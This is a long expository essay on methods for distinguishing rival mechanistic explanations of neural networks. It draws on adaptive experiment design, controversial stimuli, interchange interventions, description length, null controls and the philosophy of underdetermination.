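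The program first chose a delay of 16.1 seconds, and by bad luck the result favoured the power curve, lowering the exponential's probability from 50% to 35%. It then chose 96.4 seconds, where the exponential predicts almost no recall and the power curve predicts some. The simulated person recalled nothing, which raised the exponential's probability to 70%. Another test at nearly the same delay raised it to 98%. Experiments that used random delays, or a standard set of ten, typically needed about 180 answers to give similar evidence, twice as many as the adaptive experiment.

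Experiments with real people gave less clear results. Cavagnaro and colleagues had participants memorise six words, read other words aloud during the delay, and then try to recall the list. They ran the experiment four times, each time in five stages with a new participant at every stage. They tested a hyperbolic curve alongside the exponential and power curves. Two runs favoured the power curve, with final probabilities of 89% and over 99%. The other two were inconclusive, and the power curve came last in both.

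The likely cause is that participants differed. The program treated all five people in a run as one source of data, so it could mistake a difference between people for evidence about the curve. A few people might also forget differently from the rest. The researchers suggest testing the same person at every stage.

An adaptive experiment also depends on the initial probabilities of the parameter values. *Knowing what to know* found that its adaptive method beats other sequential methods even when these probabilities are wrong, but it tested the method for estimating the parameters of one model, not for choosing between models.

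Adaptive testing is less useful when both hypotheses about a network are fixed programs. The researcher can then list in advance every input for which the two programs' predictions differ, and each of these inputs provides about the same evidence. Adaptive testing becomes useful when someone revises a hypothesis in response to the results.

### Whether the true model would win

A researcher can use cross-fitting to check, before running an experiment, whether the experiment would identify the right model. The researcher simulates data from each model, fits both models to each simulated data set, and counts how often the model that generated the data fits better.

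Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, tested how well the designs of 16 published studies could separate four models of forgetting. They generated 1,000 data sets from each model under each design. Under the design of a 1925 experiment, data from a hyperbolic curve favored that curve by an average of only 4.5 nats over a rival model, the sum of two exponentials and a constant. Data from the rival favored the rival by an average of 23.5 nats. The rival has five adjustable parameters and the hyperbolic curve has two, so the rival can fit the hyperbolic curve's data much better than the hyperbolic curve can fit the rival's. A narrow lead for the more flexible model in that experiment would therefore be weak evidence for it, while a large lead could rule out the simpler curve.

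Navarro and colleagues also found that many of the studies could not have distinguished the models. Twelve of the 25 combinations of delays and sample sizes gave no model an average lead of more than 10 nats over any other. Larger samples helped most. With six delays, going from 280 to 1,728 observations at each delay raised one average lead from 3.9 to 94.3 nats. Of the 77 real data sets from these studies, 70–81% were typical of both models, depending on the pair of models.

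Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Roger Ratcliff and their colleagues published a related method in the same year. They fitted each model to the real data and then simulated new data from the fitted models, whereas Navarro's team drew parameters from each model's whole range. Researchers can use Wagenmakers's method to interpret a particular result and Navarro's to decide whether an experiment is worth running.

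Cross-fitting can also reveal a bias towards simple models. Researchers often penalise a model for having more parameters. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* reports that under simple, hand-made designs, this penalty often led to data from a complex model being attributed to a simpler one, sometimes so often that guessing would have been more accurate. Both models fitted the simple experiment about equally well, so the penalty determined which one was selected. More complicated, computer-optimised designs made the models' predictions differ enough to outweigh the penalty.

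### Images on which vision models disagree

Neural networks that recognise images pose the same problem on a larger scale. Many classify ordinary photographs almost perfectly, so they agree with each other and with people, but they may rely on different features. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical network that tells pets from wild animals by the type of camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Testing the network on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal that it relies on the camera.

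One way to test two networks against each other is to create images that they classify differently. Suppose network A should classify the image as a 7 and network B as a 3. The image's score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.2 to 7, the score is 0.8. Starting from random noise, a program changes the image a little at a time to raise the score. At least one of the networks will then fail to predict what a person sees in the resulting image.

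The researchers compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 images designed to make two of the networks disagree, along with 100 ordinary digits. The network that best predicted people's judgments learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. Most of the others learn only to tell the digits apart. Images designed to make two of these networks disagree often looked like meaningless patterns to people, which is evidence against both networks. None of the nine fully explained the human judgments.

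*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) later measured how much choosing the images helps to tell networks apart. The researchers trained six networks of the same design on different tasks and asked which best predicts how different two faces look to people. Thirty people judged random pairs of faces, another 30 judged pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, and a third group judged pairs optimised to make the networks' predictions differ. With random or evenly spaced pairs, no network was significantly better than all the others. With the optimised pairs, a network trained to recover the three-dimensional face behind a picture beat the other five, and did so again on a second optimised set.

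The evenly spaced pairs did little to separate the six networks, though they had seemed like a good design. People judged the pairs very consistently, but all six networks predicted those judgments almost as well as possible, and even consistent data can't distinguish models that make the same predictions. Golan and colleagues also point out that the winning network had an advantage, because it was trained on faces from the same program that produced the test faces.

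Their program maximised the margin by which each network, if it were the true model, would outperform its best competitor. For every competitor, the calculation used the layer that fitted best. This is close to Atkinson and Fedorov's idea, but with a choice of layer instead of parameters.

### A procedure for networks

To compare two mechanistic explanations, we need pairs of a base and a source on which they predict different outputs. The methods above suggest the following procedure:

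1. Write each hypothesis as a program that takes a base and a source and returns the output it predicts after the swap.
2. Run both programs on every pair of inputs, or on a large sample if there are too many.
3. Keep the pairs on which the predictions differ, and set aside some on which they agree.
4. If the hypotheses need learned alignment maps, fit one for each on separate inputs, with the same type of map and the same amount of training.
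5. Make the swaps in the network and count how often each hypothesis is right.
6. Revise the losing hypothesis as favourably as possible, find new pairs on which it still disagrees with the winner, and test again.

The programs are tiny compared with the network, so the second step takes little compute. If two hypotheses differ on one pair in 100, a search through a million pairs should find about 10,000 on which they differ, and the network has to run on only a few of them.

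The search may also show that the choice of pairs hardly matters. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $X+Y+Z$, and one hypothesis is that a certain site carries $X+Y$. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates a swap with (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 9, 7) as the source. The site receives 3 + 9 = 12, and adding the base's 8 gives 20. A rival hypothesis might be that the site carries $Y+Z$, in which case it would receive 9 + 7 = 16, and adding the base's 4 would also give 20. This pair therefore can't separate the two hypotheses. They agree only when $X-Z$ is the same in the base and the source, as it is here (−4 in both). For random numbers from 1 to 10, this happens in only 6.7% of pairs, so random pairs would do almost as well as chosen ones.

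If no pair of inputs separates the hypotheses, the researcher can change what the network has to output. Feucht and her co-authors did this by moving the state from a month question into an addition prompt.

Standard benchmarks don't search for inputs that separate two particular hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues fix the source input for every base input in advance, to test all methods on the same pairs, and they note that the choice of source largely defines the task. In their multiple-choice tasks, the source has different answer symbols or a different order of answers. These pairs are useful for comparing methods, but two given hypotheses may make the same predictions on nearly all of them.

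The kept pairs should also be balanced, so that each hypothesis predicts no change equally often. A swap at a site that does nothing leaves the base's output unchanged, which can look like a success for whichever hypothesis predicted no change. In the XOR example, algorithms A and B disagree on six pairs of base and source. B predicts no change on three of them, and A predicts no change on the other three. An inactive site gets a perfect score for B if only the first three pairs are used, but produces a tie if all six are used, which correctly suggests that neither hypothesis is right.

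Learned maps make the fourth step the hardest, because two separately trained maps might both succeed on the disputed pairs. Testing on new names and trying the same maps on a random network make this less likely. Alternatively, one map can be trained on pairs where the two hypotheses agree, so that the targets favour neither, and then used to test both hypotheses. But the agreed pairs may not contain enough information to find the right map. For example, if every base and source is 00 or 10, training cannot show whether a direction carries A's variable or B's.

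The last step, which applies Atkinson and Fedorov's principle to networks, is to revise the losing hypothesis's choice of layer or map and test it again. The hypothesis may have lost because its supporters picked the wrong layer or the wrong kind of map, even though the algorithm is correct. The new test needs new input pairs, because someone who revises a hypothesis after seeing the results can make it fit them.

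### How many pairs are enough

A disputed pair yields 2.65 nats of expected evidence if the network has two possible answers and follows the true hypothesis 95% of the time. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. A pair on which the hypotheses agree contributes nothing, so the number of pairs depends on how the researcher picks them:

| Pairs tested | Expected evidence per pair | Pairs needed |
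|---|---|---|
| Only disputed pairs | 2.65 nats | about 3 |
| Random, rivals differ on 6 in 16 | 0.99 nats | about 7 |
| Random, rivals differ on 1 in 100 | 0.027 nats | about 260 |

These are averages, and a small test can do worse by chance. Each disputed pair multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of the hypothesis it supports. Three results in favour of the true hypothesis give odds of 6,859 to 1, but there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three will support the other hypothesis. Testing five disputed pairs gives about a 98% chance of reaching 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis. A researcher could instead keep testing until one hypothesis is three results ahead, which takes 3.3 pairs on average.

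The result is sensitive to the assumed 95%. If the network follows the true hypothesis only 80% of the time, a disputed pair gives 0.83 nats, and the researcher needs about nine such pairs. The pairs that the researcher set aside can help check the assumption. Both hypotheses make the same prediction on them, so the researcher can measure how often the network follows it.

The calculation also assumes that the exceptions are independent. Fifty sentences that differ only in a name may provide little more evidence than one. If the network departs from the true hypothesis on a class of inputs, and the disputed pairs all come from that class, adding more such pairs will make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. It is better to spread the pairs over different kinds of input.

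The figures apply only when the researcher tests both hypotheses with the same swap, such as swapping a whole state or a particular unit, and not when each hypothesis has its own learned map.

### Three ways to find out what Ann loves

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed pairs of this kind to study how a language model answers a question about a list. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The accepted explanation was that the model works out that Tim's clause is fourth and retrieves the answer from that position. They also considered that the model might look for the clause containing Tim's name, or that an earlier step might already have produced a pointer to the answer itself.

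On an ordinary question, all three explanations predict "tea". The researchers therefore wrote a second prompt with a rearranged list (Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea) and a question about Ann instead of Tim. They used the new prompt as the source and swapped in the model's state at the last word, just before it retrieves the answer. The predictions for the original list are then all different:

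| What the state carries | Value in the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | second | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | none | tea |

No hypothesis predicts "tea", the output if the swap changes nothing, so none can score by predicting no effect. The swap replaces the whole state, so the result doesn't depend on a learned map that could be wrong.

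In lists of 20 clauses, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the name and the pointer mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the predicted position, so the model may represent position only roughly. Earlier researchers had found strong evidence for position, but they used lists of two or three clauses, which have few or no middle clauses.

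It was still unclear whether the model answered "pie" because the state contained a pointer to "pie" or because it already contained the answer. The researchers therefore wrote new sources in which Ann loves cod, which the original list doesn't mention. A pointer to "cod" would lead to nothing in that list, but a stored answer would still produce "cod". After the same swap, the model did not say "cod". It did when the researchers made the swap one layer later, so it can name a food that is missing from the list. This is good evidence that the state at the earlier layer contained a pointer.

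Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The combination scored 0.95. The accepted explanation, which uses position alone, scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for treating every clause as equally likely. But that comparison is unfair, because it assumes that the model always has the exact position. When they let the position be approximate, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which part of the clause the question asked about, which is still lower than the combination's score.

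The scores compare averages over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so they don't show whether the model combines all three mechanisms on every prompt or relies on different ones for different prompts. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Practising on known algorithms

A researcher can test the whole procedure on networks whose algorithm is known. Tracr can produce such networks by converting a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. To cross-fit two hypotheses, the researcher would build a network that implements each one and run the procedure on both networks. Each hypothesis should outperform the other on the network that implements it. If one hypothesis outperforms the other on both networks, either it or its alignment map is too flexible for the test.

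Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, used a Tracr network to measure how many random interventions it takes to detect a wrong explanation. The network ranks each number in a list by counting how many others are smaller. The wrong explanation is the same except that when the smallest number comes first, it predicts the highest rank for that number instead of the lowest. The smallest number comes first in a random list of $\ell$ numbers with probability $1/\ell$, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about $2.5\,\ell$ random interventions.

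The number of interventions needed depended on how rarely the two explanations disagreed, not on the size of the network. For a list of 12 numbers, about 30 were needed. Someone who compared the two explanations beforehand would put the smallest number at the front and need only one intervention. The researchers leave choosing interventions adaptively to future work.

They also planted six kinds of error in small causal models to test which measures would detect them. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected only two. It checks the final output, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate variable. It also doesn't change the parts of the network that an explanation treats as irrelevant. In one case, such a part did influence the result, and measures that never changed it missed the error no matter how many interventions they used. The team's own measure, which also changes the supposedly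 irrelevant parts at random, detected all six errors.

So if an explanation includes the claim that nothing else in the network matters, the researcher should also disturb everything else and see whether the predictions still hold. In one of the six cases, however, random disturbances made a valid explanation look worse and the invalid one harder to detect.

Success on these networks is necessary but doesn't guarantee success on trained ones. Tracr keeps each variable in its own direction, whereas training may spread variables across directions or store them along curves. Méloux and colleagues also wrote the map between network and explanation by hand, so their results don't show whether the wrong explanation would have passed with a learned map. They acknowledge that their measure can't rule out a map contrived to make it pass.

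### Odd inputs and untidy swaps

Inputs that separate two hypotheses are often strange. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* advises researchers to take surprising designs seriously, because they may reveal subtle differences between models. Golan and colleagues also see unfamiliar images as useful, because they show a network's inductive biases outside the range of its training data. But a mechanistic explanation usually concerns ordinary behaviour. A language model might work as hypothesis A describes on meaningless strings of words, but as B describes on English sentences. Searching only among ordinary prompts avoids this problem but finds fewer pairs on which the hypotheses disagree. The lists of names and foods are a good compromise, because each prompt is normal and only the combination is unusual.

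A swap may also move more than the variable under test. Researchers can check for this by using base and source inputs that give the variable the same value. In the XOR example, $u$ is 1 for both 01 and 11, and $p$ is 0 for both, so Algorithms A and B both predict that a swap between these inputs will not change the output. If the output does change, the site also carries other information.

### When both hypotheses are wrong

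Methods for choosing inputs compare only hypotheses that someone has written down. Cavagnaro and colleagues warn that their designs may be optimal only for the models they included, so they recommend using the method to confirm a choice among a few strong candidates rather than to explore.

In the XOR example, tests chosen to separate two hypotheses can strongly favour a false one. Suppose, as before, that the site carries only the first input, $a$. A researcher who knows only hypotheses A and B tests three pairs on which they disagree, with bases 00, 01 and 10 and sources 01, 00 and 01 respectively. The network outputs 0, 1 and 0, as B predicts. By the calculation above, the odds are 6,859 to 1 in favour of B, even though B is false.

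The other three disputed pairs all favour A, so testing all six would have given a tie, which would have suggested that both hypotheses might be wrong. The ten pairs on which A and B agree show this more clearly, because the network contradicts both hypotheses on four of them, including the two swaps between 01 and 11. The procedure therefore reserves some pairs on which the hypotheses agree, because these can show that the researcher needs a third hypothesis, even though they can't help to choose between A and B.

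## What to conclude when no available test decides

A researcher can run every test they can think of and still have two explanations left. They must then decide what to believe, what to publish and whether to act on either explanation. Some researchers see no problem in having two explanations, while others propose extra criteria for choosing between them.

### Settling for prediction and control

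If both explanations predict what the network will do and show how to change it, perhaps we can use either. Neel Nanda and his colleagues took a similar view in a December 2025 blog post. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda's group wants researchers to judge their work by results on practical tasks, chosen so that success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal.

A false theory can predict and control things for a long time. In the nineteenth century, many doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, points out that foul-smelling places had more disease, and that cleaning them up often improved health. But miasma theory and germ theory make different predictions about water that smells clean and carries cholera, which would still have endangered a city that had only removed its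 smells.

McCormick also uses Mendel's peas as an example. Crossing two hybrid plants gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this ratio by hereditary factors that each parent passes on. A cruder rule fits the same counts exactly: every pea is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. If we cross a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, but the cruder rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

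McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on crosses between hybrids and used them to predict the outcome of this other cross. Their predictions differed, even among networks that had predicted the original cross about equally well. On average, the four probabilities predicted by each of these networks differed from the group's mean by a total of 0.095. This fell to 0.029 when the training data included other labelled crosses. Some of that drop is expected, because the training data now covered the cross in question.

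Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to Nanda's position. Success on a practical task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task and fail elsewhere. For example, researchers have edited facts in language models and found that the models gave the old answer when the question was paraphrased. So anyone who plans to use an explanation outside the conditions it was tested in needs to know where its predictions differ from those of its rivals.

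If no test can settle the disagreement, it may still be possible to choose a sensible action. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst shortfall from the best possible choice is smallest. Suppose two explanations place the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour in different layers, and a developer has to decide which layers to edit before releasing the model. Leaving the mechanism in place costs 10, and each edit costs 2 because it damages other abilities. The best choice, editing only the right layer, therefore costs 2, and regret is any cost above that:

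| Layers edited | Regret if it is in layer 5 | Regret if it is in layer 9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The developer should edit both layers, and can do so without deciding which explanation is true. The answer could change with different costs. If each edit cost 6, the worst-case regret would be 6 for editing both layers and 4 for editing neither.

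### Choosing the shorter explanation

Many scientists would break the tie by choosing the simpler explanation. The usual way to make this precise is minimum description length, which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) presents as a balance between fitting the data and keeping the model simple. We choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

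where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to write down the data with its help.

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm $A$ and an alignment map $\tau$. If $R$ stands for the results of the interchange interventions, the score becomes

$$L(A) + L(\tau) + L(R \mid A, \tau).$$

The last term is large if the explanation gets many results wrong. Without the middle term, the sum would not count the bits needed for the lookup tables that let any algorithm fit. In the XOR example, such a table required twelve choices between outputs of 0 and 1, which takes 12 bits. Specifying a rotation's angle to one part in 256 takes 8 bits.

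Counting the adjustable numbers in a map is not enough. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* warns that even small weights can "smuggle" information through high-precision values. A single number with twelve binary digits could store the whole XOR table.

The result also depends on which parts of the map we count. At 8 bits per number, a full rotation of a 768-unit layer takes about 2.4 million bits. A lookup table for every swap among 1,000 sentences, with two possible answers per swap, takes 999,000 bits. But if the hypothesis concerns one direction in the layer, we need only the 767 numbers that specify it, or about 6,100 bits.

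In a general programming language, the lookup table can have a much shorter description still. Its entries are the algorithm's predictions, so a short program can rebuild them. For each swap, the program runs the algorithm and then searches for unused activations that make the network give the predicted answer. The program's length hardly grows with the number of sentences. Description length therefore penalises such a map only if the coding language prevents the map from running the algorithm and the network.

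The coding language can also change which algorithm is shorter. With AND, OR and NOT as the basic gates, algorithm A for XOR takes four gates and algorithm B takes five. If the basic gates are OR and "x and not y", B takes three and A takes four, with $v$ stored as its opposite. An algorithm's lengths in two general-purpose languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. The translator is short relative to a long description, but it may be longer than the difference in length between two small algorithms.

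Prequential coding does not require encoding the map itself. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, its score depends on the learning algorithm instead of a penalty for the model's complexity. To apply it to alignment maps, a researcher would encode each result using a map trained on the earlier ones. Each new yes-or-no result would continue to take about one bit to encode if the map only memorised, but would soon take much less if the map had found a general rule. The ranking of the rival explanations could still change with the training method.

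Researchers also have to choose what to describe. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that some methods look for short descriptions of activations and others for short descriptions of the weights in use. The aim is a short description of the computation, which neither approach is guaranteed to provide.

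Even an agreed measure of simplicity may not leave only one explanation. In their exhaustive searches, Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single one out. They also question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

The smallest circuit can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to produce the output, so two circuits tie for smallest. If the first unit is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only the second unit predicts 0. The same test on the second unit refutes the other small circuit. The larger circuit, which contains both units, is correct.

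McCormick accepts simplicity as a way to choose between explanations, provided researchers declare it as an assumption, define it and list the explanations it excludes. Manski, however, knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Neural networks might be an exception if training favours simple solutions. Wurgaft's team found that transformers started with the simpler of two strategies but often moved to the more complex one later.

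### Asking for different kinds of evidence

An explanation becomes more credible when it passes tests of different kinds. Méloux and colleagues see promise in a 2024 framework by Martina Vilas and others that requires an explanation to meet many criteria at once. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out the separate inferences that a researcher has to justify. They start from the principle that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. They then recommend that researchers:

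1. Treat the object of study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies.
2. Distinguish information that the network contains from information it uses.
3. Distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence about what it does.
4. Distinguish what the components do from how they depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions or retrained networks, and reconsider the original object of study in light of it.

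In one of their examples, mice were preparing to move, and neurons in both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each half might have sustained this activity alone, both might have held redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues conclude that the halves are partly redundant and that either can restore the other, which silencing only one half would not have been enough to show.

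These principles do not require a fixed number of independent confirmations. Hu and colleagues require independent evidence for conclusions about the outside world, such as biology, that are drawn from a network's mechanism, but independence also matters for claims about the network itself. If two tests each pass a false explanation 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will pass it only 4% of the time. If both tests use the same misleading alignment map, they could still both pass it 20% of the time.

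Different kinds of evidence can't help us choose between two rival explanations that predict the same result each time, though they can make both more credible than other explanations.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to respond to the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

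Interpretability has similar false positives, some of which this correction doesn't remove. The paper describes probes that used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained model's scores were not significantly higher than the copies' scores at any layer. Random layers can pass on enough information about the words for a probe to work.

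Comparing a result with random networks in this way is a null control. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach 1/21, or 0.048.

A null control can show that an explanation is no better than an explanation of a random network, but two rivals may both pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates errors caused by limited data from non-identifiability, which more data can't resolve. If two explanations agree on the probability of every possible result, and we start out thinking one is twice as likely as the other, we will still think so after a million results.

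The paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which candidate explanations they allow and how they measure error. If several candidates do equally well, researchers should report all of them. Asking fewer questions can't reduce them to one, because it can only let more candidates through. Allowing fewer candidates from the start can leave just one, but that result then depends on the researchers' assumption about which candidates to allow.

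Manski's work on missing data shows how to report what remains unknown. Suppose a researcher can test only the kinds of prompt that make up 80% of a model's use, and an explanation is right on 95% of those prompts. Its accuracy over all prompts is between 76% and 96%, depending on how often it is right on the untested 20%. Testing more prompts of the same kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not narrow the 20-point range.

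### Whether a tie can last

Philosophers use the term contrastive underdetermination for a situation in which the evidence supports two or more incompatible theories equally well. In 1991, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories that predict the same observations now may later predict different ones. Deriving predictions from a theory requires auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how an instrument works, and scientists revise those assumptions and invent new instruments. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favour one of two theories with the same predictions, for example by supporting a broader theory that implies only one of them.

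The history of serial and parallel processing fits their first argument well, because the models predicted the same response times until psychologists began to slow each process separately. Neural networks are a less favourable case in one way. Researchers can already read and change every activation, so there is no better measuring instrument to wait for. But they have tried only a tiny share of the possible inputs and interventions. They might also find good reasons to restrict the alignment maps, which would change the auxiliary assumptions.

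In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of when a theory nobody had yet thought of would have fitted the same evidence. Manski quotes an earlier version of this point from John Stuart Mill, who thought there were probably many possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

This has already happened on a small scale in interpretability. Two teams proposed rival accounts of how networks combine permutations, and a third team later found a more complete account that explained what was right about both. In that case, people could understand the missing explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures that networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding, but it leaves the arguments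 for this to future work.

Researchers can measure how much their current explanations leave unexplained, even though they can't list the ones they haven't thought of. If the best explanation wrongly predicts the effects of 30% of interventions, there is room for a better one. A perfect score is less informative, since an unknown rival might get one too.

### One theory in two notations

Sometimes there is no need to choose between two explanations because they are the same explanation stated differently. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues cite as incompatible theories with identical predictions, may be one theory in two notations.

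Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. The Lagrangian form describes its state by position $q$ and velocity $\dot q$, and the Hamiltonian form by position and momentum $p$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - \tfrac12 kq^2, \qquad \mathcal{H} = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kq^2.$$

The Lagrangian form gives the equation of motion $m\ddot q = -kq$. The Hamiltonian form gives two equations, $\dot q = p/m$ and $\dot p = -kq$. Substituting $p = m\dot q$ into the second gives $m\ddot q = -kq$ again. The translation $p = m\dot q$ is invertible and also covers interventions, since a kick that adds 2 to the velocity adds $2m$ to the momentum. In this example, we don't have to choose between velocity and momentum as the real property of the mass.

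The spring is therefore a poor example of incompatible theories, though philosophers still argue about the general case. For some systems, the momenta do not determine the velocities, so the simple translation has no inverse. Jill North argued in 2009 that the two forms are different theories because they attribute different amounts of structure to the world. A clearer example of underdetermination comes from quantum mechanics. Particles always have definite positions in Bohmian mechanics but not in the many-worlds interpretation, yet the two are usually taken to predict the same experimental results.

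We can reasonably treat two explanations of a network as differing only in notation if we can translate each variable separately, without moving it to another part of the network, and every intervention has the same effect under both. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 is a change of this kind. The two equality circuits differ in more than notation, because translating one into the other combines two gates to create a variable that neither gate carries.

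The choice between two explanations can matter even when we can translate one into the other variable by variable. McCormick notes that a quantity and its logarithm can fit the same evidence but lead to different claims about whether effects are additive. The explanations are equivalent only if we translate the intervention along with the variable, as with adding 1 to a calculating machine's register.

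The precision we need also depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, someone who wants to steer a model may need to identify only the group of directions that represents a concept, while someone who wants to edit individual facts has to separate the directions within that group.

If two explanations really conflict, a new theory might keep only what they share or include both as special cases. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) warns that this can make matters worse, because there are now three theories to choose from. We need a further reason to prefer the new theory, such as that it explains more. Even then, the original question may stay open. For example, the general algorithm McCracken's team proposed for modular addition doesn't determine whether a particular network adds points or angles.

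### Reporting the explanations that remain

Researchers often describe a result as though only one explanation remained. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

When several explanations remain, no method can reliably name the true one. Suppose two of them predict the same data but give different answers to a question. Any method that must pick one answer from the data will have the same chance of picking a given answer whichever explanation is true. McCormick proves that such a method will, in the worst case, be wrong at least half the time.

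But a question can have a definite answer even if the explanation is unknown. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of explanations that remain, and $q(M)$ for the answer that explanation $M$ gives to a question. The evidence supports the set of answers

$$\{q(M) : M \in \mathcal{M}\}.$$

If all the remaining explanations lead to the same answer, researchers can report it with as much confidence as they have in the list of explanations. Otherwise, they should report every answer that the remaining explanations lead to.

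McCormick proposes attaching a short "mechanism card" to every mechanistic claim, stating its assumptions, what the evidence establishes and at least one result that would refute it. Joshi and colleagues also ask for the exact quantity measured and the interventions allowed. A report on whether Llama-3.1-8B stores a carried digit in the plane that Sutter's team studied might look like this:

| Part of the report | Contents |
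|---|---|
| Evidence and assumptions | Two-digit addition; swaps at layer 20 through a learned linear map; deletion of the plane |
| Explanations that remain | Llama normally uses the plane and has a backup; it stores the carry elsewhere; it adds without a separate carry variable |
| Tests that could separate them | Check whether later components change their activity when the plane is deleted; look for a carry elsewhere and delete both locations together |
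| Claims common to all three | Changing the state in this plane can change the answer by 10; deleting the plane leaves accuracy at 98.8% |

The report should also say which explanations the evidence favours. Here, the evidence that the plane is a false feature counts against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The claims that all three explanations share are already useful. Someone who wants to stop Llama from adding knows that deleting this plane isn't enough, whichever explanation is right. If someone proposes a fourth explanation, readers can check it against the listed results and see whether it challenges any other shared claim.
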